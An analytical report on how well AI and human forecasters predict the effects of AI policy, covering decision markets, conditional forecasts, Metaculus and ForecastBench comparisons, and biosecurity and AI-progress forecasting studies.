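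The solution is to make the decision partly random, so that every option has some chance of being chosen. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) summarises the theorem that a decision market of this kind always rewards honesty if and only if this condition holds. The organiser also has to scale up the winnings and losses on unlikely options. If the first rule still has a 1% chance of adoption after its forecast rises to 30%, the organiser multiplies both by 100 in that market. As *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains, a trader then earns on average what she would in an ordinary prediction market. Honesty is now worth about $2,200 to her, so she has no reason to hide what she knows. But the sponsor has to be able to pay up to $1 million if the rule is adopted, and traders have to be able to cover losses a hundred times larger.

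Randomising also solves the problem with the licensing law, but only if bets count solely when the decision is random. Suppose Congress commits to a 10% chance that a coin toss will decide whether the law passes. If bets count only when the coin decides, the prices will be 2.0% with the law and 3.6% without it, because the coin toss doesn't depend on incidents. If bets also count when Congress decides in the usual way, the prices will be 3.9% with the law and 2.5% without it, and the law will still look harmful.

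A legislature would struggle to defend such a lottery. By giving the law a 5% chance of random rejection, it would accept up to 0.08 percentage points of extra catastrophe risk to get an honest forecast. An agency could more easily randomise small, repeated decisions, such as which AI companies to audit first, though the results would provide little evidence about the effect of a national law.

Several other designs avoid the lottery. In the 2021 paper on creditworthiness, people report their beliefs at the same time, without seeing each other's, so nobody can tell which option will win. This requires everyone to start from the same probabilities, but experts and superforecasters start from different ones on AI risk. Chen and colleagues' *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* also analyses a simpler method, in which the decision maker asks a single expert for a recommendation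 and pays the expert so that they have a stake in a good outcome. This method loses the main advantage of a market, which is combining what many people know.

Dynomight proves that no payout formula can make traders bid their true beliefs in every case if the market always cancels its bets below some closing price. Two traders may agree about everything that would happen if the bets stood, but disagree about what would happen if the market cancelled them. They would bid the same amount, even though one expects a much worse outcome overall.

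People with a stake in the decision may also try to manipulate the market. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* studies markets that decide on proposals by forecasting their effect on a cryptocurrency's value. It describes ways for a proposer to make a proposal look valuable without creating any value, and concludes that human reviewers still have to screen proposals. A company with a lot to lose from a licensing law would have a similar motive.

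### Conditioning on more variables

The official could leave the decision process alone and ask more detailed questions. In the licensing case she needs the risk with and without the law, both after an incident and without one, and the probability of an incident. She then averages over the two situations, as in the calculation of the 2.0% and 3.6%. For a set of background situations *i*, the formula is

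$$P(C\mid do(L))=\sum_i P(C\mid L,i)\,P(i)$$

This works only if *i* covers everything that affects both the law and the risk. Whether a real law passes would also depend on who controls Congress, how fast AI is advancing, what China is doing and much else. Ten such variables, each with two possible values, make 1,024 situations, and each situation needs one forecast with the law and one without it, for a total of 2,048. No market could attract traders to that many contracts, most of which would end in refunds. An AI forecaster could make all 2,048 forecasts for about $1,200, at the 60 cents a question that FutureSearch spent on its Kalshi run. At least one company already does something like this, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

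Adding variables can also distort the estimate. Suppose the law works by making companies withhold dangerous models. If the official compares only cases in which companies withhold the same number of models, she removes the benefit she is trying to measure. She should include variables that are settled before the law passes and leave out its consequences. Adding variables also can't correct for information that only the decision makers have.

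### Asking an AI forecaster for the effect

An AI forecaster doesn't need a payout, so a user can ask it directly what effect a policy would have, although nobody will be able to grade the answer. Astral Codex Ten recommends this because no resolution criteria can make a conditional market express the causal claim its creator probably had in mind.

The wording of the request matters a great deal. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* reports that a staff member asked Claude Opus 5 two ordinary conditional questions about the chance of an event, caused mainly by AI, that does more than $1 billion in damage. The model gave such an event a 62% chance if the United States passed a pause on training the most advanced AI by the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't. It gave the pause itself a 1.5% chance and reasoned that a Republican Congress would pass one within weeks only after a severe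 shock. The 62% therefore reflected the likely reason for a pause, rather than a prediction that the pause would cause disasters. The licensing example showed the same pattern, but here the forecasts come from a real model and the gap is much larger.

FutureSearch now sells what it calls decision forecasts. The user lists the options, such as giving an organisation $0, $100 or $1,000. The system prompts its AI forecaster to imagine being in the room with a decision maker who will choose soon, and to treat each option as a separate hypothetical. The forecaster should count all the consequences, including other people's reactions. For example, a public grant might attract more donors than an anonymous one.

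FutureSearch expects this to work only if a specific person is deciding, supplies the relevant context, will decide soon and can't easily reverse the decision. A grantmaker usually meets all four conditions. A pause law meets few of them, because hundreds of legislators decide and a later Congress can repeal it. FutureSearch admits it hasn't fixed that example. The official would do better to ask about something she controls, such as whether her department should publish a draft bill. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* recommends an ordinary conditional forecast for conditions the user doesn't control.

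FutureSearch's evidence for the method is that the AI's written reasoning looks like the advice of a good human forecaster. The company also cites its track record on ordinary questions. But an AI can avoid the obvious mistake about shocks and still badly misjudge how much a law would help.

There is some reason to worry about this. Some AI systems did worse on the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and these systems seemed not to fully understand what a condition was. Researchers at the institute expect gradual improvement, but in 2026 they still thought the systems were worse than top superforecasters at such questions, and they were preparing a benchmark to measure the difference.

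### Tests in a strategy game

Researchers can score causal forecasts in a simulated world that they can run twice. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*, in which several computer-controlled nations build cities, develop technology and fight. An AI forecaster reads a report on the game at turn 60 and answers questions about later turns, such as whether a nation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. To test causal forecasts, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing, and let the altered copy run.

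They tried two changes: switching a nation's government to a republic, and adding 500 gold to its treasury. They then checked whether telling a model about the change brought its forecasts closer to what happened in the altered game. Forecasts improved on average for all nine models they compared, though only modestly, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold.

A separate check on Claude Opus 4.5 is harder to interpret. Its Brier score was 0.169 on the ordinary questions and 0.165 on questions with an added condition that changed nothing, so conditional wording alone didn't make its forecasts less accurate. With the switch to a republic, its score rose to 0.360, much worse than the 0.25 it would have received for answering 50% every time. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the model was responding to the content of the change. The score may have worsened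 because the model adjusted its forecasts too much, or because the altered games were harder to predict.

The experiment doesn't yet show whether the models can distinguish causation from correlation. To test that, researchers would also have to ask the models what usually happens in games where a nation becomes a republic on its own, and check that the answer differs when somebody imposes the change. Lee and colleagues describe such a comparison but haven't released one, and they call the existing tests demonstrations. Each altered game also ran only once, so luck affects the scores. Lee and colleagues suggest running the same game many times with different random numbers.

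Freeciv is hard to forecast. The nine models' average Brier scores on ordinary questions ranged from 0.220 to 0.313, so even the best did only slightly better than always answering 50%. At long range, the models also underestimated the risk of bad outcomes, which bears directly on forecasting catastrophes. They had to name a level that a nation's treasury had only a 10% chance of falling below, but for forecasts 180 to 210 turns ahead, the treasury fell below that level about half the time. Rule-based opponents on a fixed map are also much simpler than governments and AI companies, which can change their behaviour in response to a law.

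### Biological risk and safeguards

For policies on AI itself, the most detailed conditional forecasts come from people. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change under 13 scenarios for AI capabilities and several safeguards. These are the median expert's answers.

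| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both kinds of safeguard | 0.4% |

One safeguard was for AI companies to keep their most advanced models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions). The other was a legal requirement that sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA screen customers and orders. Together they removed about 90% of the increase in risk. The generalists gave similar answers on the capability scenarios.

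This design avoids part of the problem with the licensing law. The experts assumed the same AI capability when estimating the risk with and without safeguards, which holds fixed one obvious common cause of both safeguards and risk. But a government might impose screening because of an attack or a near miss, and an expert who considered that would give a higher figure for the world with safeguards. The 0.4% is best read as the experts' judgement of what the safeguards would do. Nobody can score it, because 2028 will happen only once, either with the safeguards or without them.

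Researchers could check whether the assumed capabilities had arrived. Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the study then implied that the median expert should raise their estimate of the risk from 0.3% to 1.5%. When the institute later surveyed 77 other experts and superforecasters on a slightly broader outcome, the median estimate was still 0.3%. The panels were different, so this doesn't prove that anyone failed to update, but it is a reason not to treat the 1.5% as a firm prediction of what people will believe once the condition is met.

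That later survey also included a causal forecast that could be scored, because it concerned a randomised trial. In summer 2025, the nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the results with the forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The figures are the percentage of novices who completed all three main tasks.

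| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecasts implied that AI would more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. Forecasters had underestimated how well AI would do on a written virology test but overestimated how much it would help a beginner in the lab. Its effect on lab work is much closer to what a policymaker cares about. This single trial had too few successes to rule out a moderate effect, and it used models from mid-2025.

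After learning the result, 26 of the 65 people who took a follow-up survey lowered their forecast of an outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also said what they would forecast if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and the median was 0.7%. A repeat could measure AI's effect on laboratory skill again, but they would still have to judge how that effect changes the risk of an outbreak.

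## Checking the track record on general questions

Nobody can score a forecast of what a law would change, so officials have to judge an AI forecaster mostly by its record on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election or how many cars Tesla will deliver next quarter. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* claimed that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on questions like these. Whether officials should believe this depends on which humans the AI forecasters were compared with, whether both groups answered the same questions at the same time, and how many questions there were.

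### Bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus has run the fairest comparison so far. In its contests, AI forecasters (bots) and ten human professionals (Pros) forecast the same events before anyone knows the outcome, so leakage isn't a concern. Metaculus chooses the Pros for their record on its site. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the contest of January to April 2026, in which 173 bots faced 297 questions. Each question was open to the bots for 90 minutes. The Pros answered a random sample of 99 questions, with three days for each, and could read and discuss one another's forecasts, which Metaculus hid from the bots.

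The main result compares two teams. Metaculus ranks the bots by their scores on the questions the Pros didn't answer, and the top ten form the bot team. If it had ranked them on the shared questions, the team would have included bots that were merely lucky on those. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. If the event happens, the bot team scores

$$100\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{Pros}}}$$

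and if it doesn't, the formula uses the probabilities of No. A negative score means that the Pros did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, adds the newest contest.

| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
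| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The summer interval is an estimate worked out from Wilson's p-value of 0.935 for the difference between the teams.

A score of −20 means that the Pros typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability than the bots did, for example 73% instead of 60%. A score of −1.25 means a difference more like 60.8% instead of 60%. The improvement between mid-2025 and spring 2026 is about four times its standard error, so luck is a poor explanation.

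The 2026 results don't prove that the two teams are equal. The spring interval allows for a Pro lead of almost 5 points, and the summer interval for a slightly larger one. Scores varied so much from question to question in spring that Metaculus would need about 1,650 shared questions to have a good chance of detecting a true gap of 1.25 points. Collecting that many would take more than five years at 99 questions a contest and three contests a year, and by then the bots would be very different.

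A single surprise can also decide a contest. If the bots give 1% to an event that the Pros give 10%, and it happens, the bots lose 230 points. Over 99 questions this lowers their average by 2.3, more than the whole gap in spring. An official who cares about unlikely disasters should want to know how well forecasters predict such events, but a contest of this size contains very few of them.

The Pros also beat the bots on 64% of the spring questions. If the teams had been equally likely to win each question, a split that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. This may show a small advantage in skill, but the Pros may instead have made more confident forecasts. A slightly more confident team wins most questions by a little and loses by a lot when the outcome is a surprise. Many of the bots' wins were by large margins, which fits this explanation.

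Individually, the Pros looked stronger than the bots. In spring, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot. But the ranking totals points across all questions, so it penalises bots that missed some. One of Preseen's two bots answered only 71 questions and had the fifth-best average, though with a very wide margin of error. Each Pro could also learn from the other nine, while the bots worked separately. By summer, the Pros held the top four places and six of the top ten.

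The official can't use these contests to choose a supplier. In the spring bot rankings, Preseen's bots came second and fifth, Mantic's fourth and Cassi's sixth, but Metaculus could not clearly distinguish between any of the top ten. Seven of the top ten bot makers were hobbyists. FutureSearch's average score would have put it in the top five, but it answered only 51 questions and finished 41st. The official also shouldn't average the forecasts of every bot she can find. Wilson reports that in summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than the top ten.

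The questions ranged from petrol prices and global temperatures to whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk. All the spring questions resolved within about five months, so the near-tie applies to short-term forecasts. The bots did better on numerical questions (3.47) than on yes-or-no questions (−2.51). That gap would matter to officials, since most of their questions would be yes-or-no, but Metaculus advises against reading much into these figures because the samples are small.

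### The FutureEval benchmark

These contests are one part of FutureEval, Metaculus's programme for tracking AI forecasting. Another part, described in Metaculus's *FutureEval*, runs ordinary models such as GPT and Claude with one fixed prompt on most of the site's open questions. Fixing the prompt makes it easier to see how much of an improvement comes from the model, whereas a company's own bot may improve because of a new model, a better scaffold or both.

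When Metaculus (2026) launched the programme in February, it projected that AI models would pass the general Metaculus community by April 2026 and the Pros by mid-2027. Astral Codex Ten extended the trend to July 2026 and added nine months of progress to account for good scaffolding, which put the best AI systems at about 31 points and the best Pros at 36. This is only an extrapolation, and it assumes that scaffolding helps every new model as much as it helped the old ones.

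The spring contest included 65 of Metaculus's own bots, nearly all with the same prompt. The best of them used GPT-5.1 and came 18th of 173. Metaculus also ran eight models at both normal and higher reasoning effort, and all eight scored better at the higher setting. If effort made no difference and the eight comparisons were independent, the chance of that result would be 0.4%, but they aren't fully independent because they all used the same questions. When a company reports a score, the official should ask which model and settings produced it, because the version she buys may be different.

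### The Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to an Economist report reprinted by the Hindustan Times, AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, with FutureSearch in fifth. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, built the winning bot and estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

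The Cup has only about fifty questions, by Astral Codex Ten's count, which leaves room for luck. In the spring bot contest, the two best bots had margins of error of roughly 6 and 9 points on about 95 shared questions. On fifty questions, these would grow to about 8 and 13 points, more than the gap between the best and worst of the ten Pros, which was under 7 points. If Cup scores vary as much, fifty questions can separate a very good forecaster from an average one but can't rank the very good ones.

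First place is even less informative when there are many entrants. Suppose forty entrants are equally skilled and luck adds a typical error of 5 points to each score. On average, the winner will finish about 11 points above the group's average through luck alone. Preseen came third in the spring Cup and missed the top five in summer, which is consistent with luck having a large effect on rank.

Three AI systems in the top five is stronger evidence than one win. If 20 of 400 equally skilled entrants were AI systems, the chance that AI systems would take at least three of the top five places would be about 0.1%. The chance would be higher if the systems ran on similar models, because they would tend to get lucky on the same questions. Still, we can reasonably conclude that the leading AI systems forecast better than the typical entrant.

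The Cup results don't show whether AI forecasters beat the best humans, because the Cup's human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with Preseen, compares such placings to exhibition results. The Metaculus bot contest held over the same summer put the bots against selected professionals, who finished narrowly ahead.

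The Cup also rewards diligence, since the entrants who are closest to the truth for longest get the most points. A bot can check every question each day. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read Amharic election results from Ethiopia's election board, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. An official would benefit from this work too, but it would help less on a question where the important evidence doesn't exist yet.

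### ForecastBench and the parity claim

ForecastBench has many more questions than the Metaculus contests, but its comparison with humans is weaker. Each round has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as Yahoo Finance, Wikipedia and a database of armed conflicts. The rest are market questions, taken from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

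The superforecasters' results come from a single round in July 2024. Dominus reports that 39 of them took part, and that 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions have since resolved. Today's AI systems have answered none of these questions, so ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty to compare the two groups. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173, where a negative number means they beat the market.

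ForecastBench then converts this into a Brier Index. If *a* is the adjusted score and *C* is the market's average Brier score over the whole pool of questions,

$$\text{Index}=100\left(1-\sqrt{C+a}\right)$$

so that 100 is perfect and answering 50% to everything scores about 50. In April 2026, *C* was about 0.056 and the superforecasters' index on market questions was 80.3. By August, harder questions had raised *C* to 0.077 and the same forecasts from 2024 scored 75.6. A reader who saw only the two published numbers might think that the superforecasters had got worse. Index values from different dates shouldn't be compared.

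In its July 2026 post, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi had the strongest result, with a p-value of 0.41. If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, luck would produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, 41% of the time. The p-values for the other systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which the institute considers the better test of judgement. On dataset questions alone, 17 AI submissions ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results.

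A high p-value is weak evidence of equality when the sample is small. On the 57 market questions, the superforecasters' adjusted score has a 95% interval from −0.0354 to −0.0016. Their sampling error alone is large enough that an AI scoring about 0.014 worse could still be statistically indistinguishable from them on these questions. The superforecasters' lead over the market is 0.0173, so this could be true even of an AI that hardly improved on the market price. The market questions also count for half of the overall score, even though there are nine times as many dataset questions. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with AI systems doing better.

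Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human score dates from 2024 and that the superforecasters worked largely alone, updated their forecasts little, and lacked the teamwork that helped them in Tetlock's project. This is a strong argument against claims that AI has overtaken superforecasters as they normally work. But the human score is the median of many people's forecasts, and such a median is usually more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. A reader of Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained that comparing this median with one model was unfair to the model.

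Good Judgment also criticises the questions. It calls some market questions dataset questions in disguise, because sports and climate databases contain the answers. Its examples include whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. This objection is only partly convincing, because a database can settle a question without making it easy to forecast. But these questions are unlike the ones officials ask about AI treaties or new security risks.

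According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, some superforecasters in a survey published in February also argued that, because several AI systems enter the benchmark every two weeks, one would eventually pass the human mark by chance. In the survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

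In its July reply, Good Judgment also said that Metaculus's Pros had won every contest by a large margin. That was correct at the time, but in September Metaculus published the spring result, which was much closer.

The institute's new round with superforecasters, due in autumn 2026, would settle much of this dispute, but no results seem to have appeared by early December. Astral Codex Ten's claim in November was still based on ForecastBench and the Metaculus Cup.

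### Did anyone beat the market price?

Every forecaster on ForecastBench can see a market price for each market question, and so could the superforecasters in 2024. An entrant that just copied the price would look like a fairly good forecaster, so in August 2026 Dominus tested whether each entry had improved on the market. Among 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better.

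With 527 tests, some entries will look better than the market by luck. A forecaster who exactly equals the market has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better. About 90 entries weren't clearly worse than the market, so luck alone should produce about two apparent winners. There were two, Cassi's system and the superforecaster median. Dominus applied a standard correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%, and neither passed.

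Without the correction, the p-values are 0.004 for Cassi and 0.017 for the superforecasters. Dominus considers these worth reporting because other people had singled out both before the analysis. That reason is reasonable for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start. It is much less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it topped the same leaderboard. A better argument for Cassi is that it also did well elsewhere. It came sixth in the spring bot contest, and in November Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 461* called it the top-ranked AI on Metaculus's leaderboard.

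The 442 failures are weaker evidence against the entries than they seem. Dominus writes that these entries lost to the market price they were shown, but they were scored against the price on the day the forecast was due, which was ten days newer. On 3,175 questions where both prices are known, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843, so an entry that copied the older price exactly would count as worse than the market. Dominus also finds that 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard scored no better than they would have by copying the older price. This comparison is rough, but it suggests that most entries added nothing to the price.

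For questions about AI policy, an experiment with ForecastBench's own models is more informative. The models answered identical sets of questions with and without the market price. Without it, their index was 51.5, little better than answering 50% every time. With it, their index was 68.1, but copying the price would have scored 70.9. These were basic models without the research tools of a system like Cassi's, so the result doesn't show that the best AI forecasters need a market. But few questions about AI policy have a market, so the result is still a reason for the official to ask for a forecaster's record on questions without one.

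Half of ForecastBench's market questions also had prices within 5 percentage points of 0 or 100%. Such questions are easy to score well on and leave little room to improve on the price. Forecasters improved most on the market price when it was near 50%. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had benefited by chance from a favorable mix of prices, and found that correcting for the mix would change their adjusted score by less than 0.001.

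The Financial Times used backtesting to compare an AI system with the market on the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment's summary, the AI did about as well as the market, but its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says that its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, they put the probability of a rate cut at 100% when the market was in the low 90s. They were right, but if the market was at 92%, their Brier score was only 0.006 better, and a forecast of 100% would have received the worst possible score if it had been wrong.

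### What trading profits show

A forecaster who copies the market price can't make money from it, so profit is evidence that a trader knows something the price doesn't reflect. A well-known example is Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that he used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months. The Hindustan Times gives the figure as $1.94 million and says the return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history.

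This is about a 55,000-fold gain, and it depends on the size and number of his bets as well as their accuracy. Suppose a trader finds contracts at 50 cents that are really worth 60, and stakes a fifth of her money on each. Ignoring fees, her money grows at an average rate of

$$0.6\ln 1.2+0.4\ln 0.8\approx 0.020$$

or about 2% a bet. After some 540 bets, $35 would typically become $1.9 million. If she staked only 2% of her money each time, the same forecasts would typically leave her with about $275. If she staked 60%, she would lose nearly everything. A huge return can therefore come from a modest advantage that a trader uses aggressively and often.

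A gain this large can also come from luck. If prices are fair, a trader with no skill has at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of ever multiplying his money this much. That chance is tiny for one trader picked in advance, but Kalshi and Polymarket have millions of users. If a million of them gambled this aggressively, up to about 18 could be expected to succeed by luck. Most people don't gamble like that, so skill is still a likely explanation. The official would learn more from the record of all the trader's bets, including whether he kept winning after people started paying attention.

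Some of his profit may also come from quick reactions or price differences rather than forecasting. A trader with $35 can exploit a badly priced market where hardly anyone trades, but such a market is too small for $1 million. The return is therefore weak evidence of how he would do on questions he didn't choose, such as the ones an official needs answered.

FutureSearch's published bets are a fairer test, because the company can't pick out its best bets afterwards. It started with $100,000 on Kalshi in June 2026 and was up 6%, or $6,000, by September. A gain of that size could easily be luck. If the company had made 100 separate bets of $1,000 at even odds, chance alone would typically move the total up or down by about $10,000.

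The same noise makes it misleading to look only at winners. Suppose 100 developers without any forecasting skill each start such a portfolio. The best of them will be up about 25% on average, and newspapers will write about that one. Correcting for this would require listing the portfolios at the start and reporting on all of them, including those their owners abandoned.

### Bright Line Watch

Most of these tests compare AI systems with professional or amateur forecasters, but a government would often ask specialists in the subject instead. In *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, sets its experts' forecasts beside those of the Metaculus community, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, and includes the AI systems' reasoning.

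The page gives no accuracy scores. The experts answered only six of the yes-or-no questions, which is too few to rank them. Suppose six independent events each have a 20% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 20% for each while another says 35%. The worse forecaster, who said 35%, will still get the better Brier score if two or more of the events happen, and there is a 34% chance of that.

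The forecasts also have different dates. Mantic's are from 16 June, Preseen's from 8 and 21 July, and FutureSearch's from 7 to 27 July. The experts could answer until 27 July, and the Metaculus figures are from 11 August. If the Metaculus community turns out to be more accurate than Mantic, that may be because it had eight more weeks of news.

Bright Line Watch publishes the experts' forecasts both as they gave them and with a correction for pessimism. This is useful to an official who hears from a panel of worried specialists, because a consistent bias can be corrected if there is a record of it. But a correction that works for American politics may not work elsewhere. The project also keeps resolved and cancelled yes-or-no questions on the page, so nobody can improve a forecaster's record by removing the failures.

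## Checking the track record on questions about AI

AI forecasters are now close to professional human forecasters in accuracy on short-term questions about elections, prices and wars. Officials working on AI safety mostly need forecasts about AI itself, and the track record on those questions is worse. Nearly all of that record comes from human forecasters, because hardly anyone has scored AI forecasters separately on questions about AI.

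### The 2022 tournament

The best-known test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. They forecast threats from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, to find out whether people who disagreed could change each other's minds, but mostly they couldn't. According to Longterm Wiki, the median expert put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

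Nobody can score those estimates yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved. Three of these results are scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
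|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected AI to advance more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further off. Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

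Experts may tend to expect fast progress in their own field. That would have made them more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, which did progress fast, even if they understood it no better. In climate technology, experts also expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and they were less accurate. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. For machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, the experts predicted 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

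Participants' accuracy on near-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk from AI, or from any other source the institute examined. This is a weak test because many of the 38 questions were about energy or weapons, so someone who was especially good at forecasting AI would hardly have stood out. Even a perfect record of predicting benchmark scores wouldn't show whether very capable AI systems would be dangerous.

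Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. Many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, on which such rules tend to do well.

### The expert panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) describes a monthly survey that the institute began in 2025. The panel has 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations, and the institute puts the same questions to superforecasters and members of the public. Many LEAP forecasts run to 2030 or 2040, so few have resolved, but two forecasts for the end of 2026 can already be compared with results.

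In a late 2025 survey, the median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a benchmark of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The 2026 question will therefore resolve at 33% or higher, more than double the forecast, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

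The test had only 15 problems, and GPT-5.2 solved five, so the miss is less dramatic than it looks. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that earlier models had already solved three different problems between them, though none had solved more than one. A model that solves five of 15 problems could have a true success rate from about 12% to 62%.

The other forecast uses a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems on software tasks. METR estimates how long a human expert would need for the longest task that a system completes 80% of the time. The figure was 1.5 hours on 20 April, when the survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview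 of Anthropic's model Mythos. Nearly all the growth the panel had expected by December had happened before the survey closed.

Both questions are about a record, which can rise but never fall. Before the deadline, new results can show that a forecast was too low, but not that it was too high. Anyone who checks the panel's forecasts halfway through a year will therefore find more underestimates than overestimates, even if the panel has no bias.

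Superforecasters are also no longer always more cautious than experts. In the spring 2026 survey, they expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. An official who still adjusted for the 2022 pattern, assuming that superforecasters expect slower progress than experts, would be wrong on this question.

Some of LEAP's broader questions will be harder to use as a test. For AGI, panelists forecast whether more than half of the panel will agree that it exists, so the question will resolve on their opinion. Forecasts worded this way are also easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report after readers of *Introducing LEAP* objected to its account of another question, on which panelists predicted the panel's later view.

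### The Millennium Prize problems

The most striking miss of 2026 was in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven Millennium Prize problems. By the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the remaining six that year.

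The 5% forecast looked high compared with the historical record. One solution in 26 years is a rate of about 4% a year, counting solutions by anyone. The forecast agreed with an earlier one from the Manifold market *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030*, which stood at 31% in July 2025. That is about 4% per half-year if spread evenly over the remaining four and a half years.

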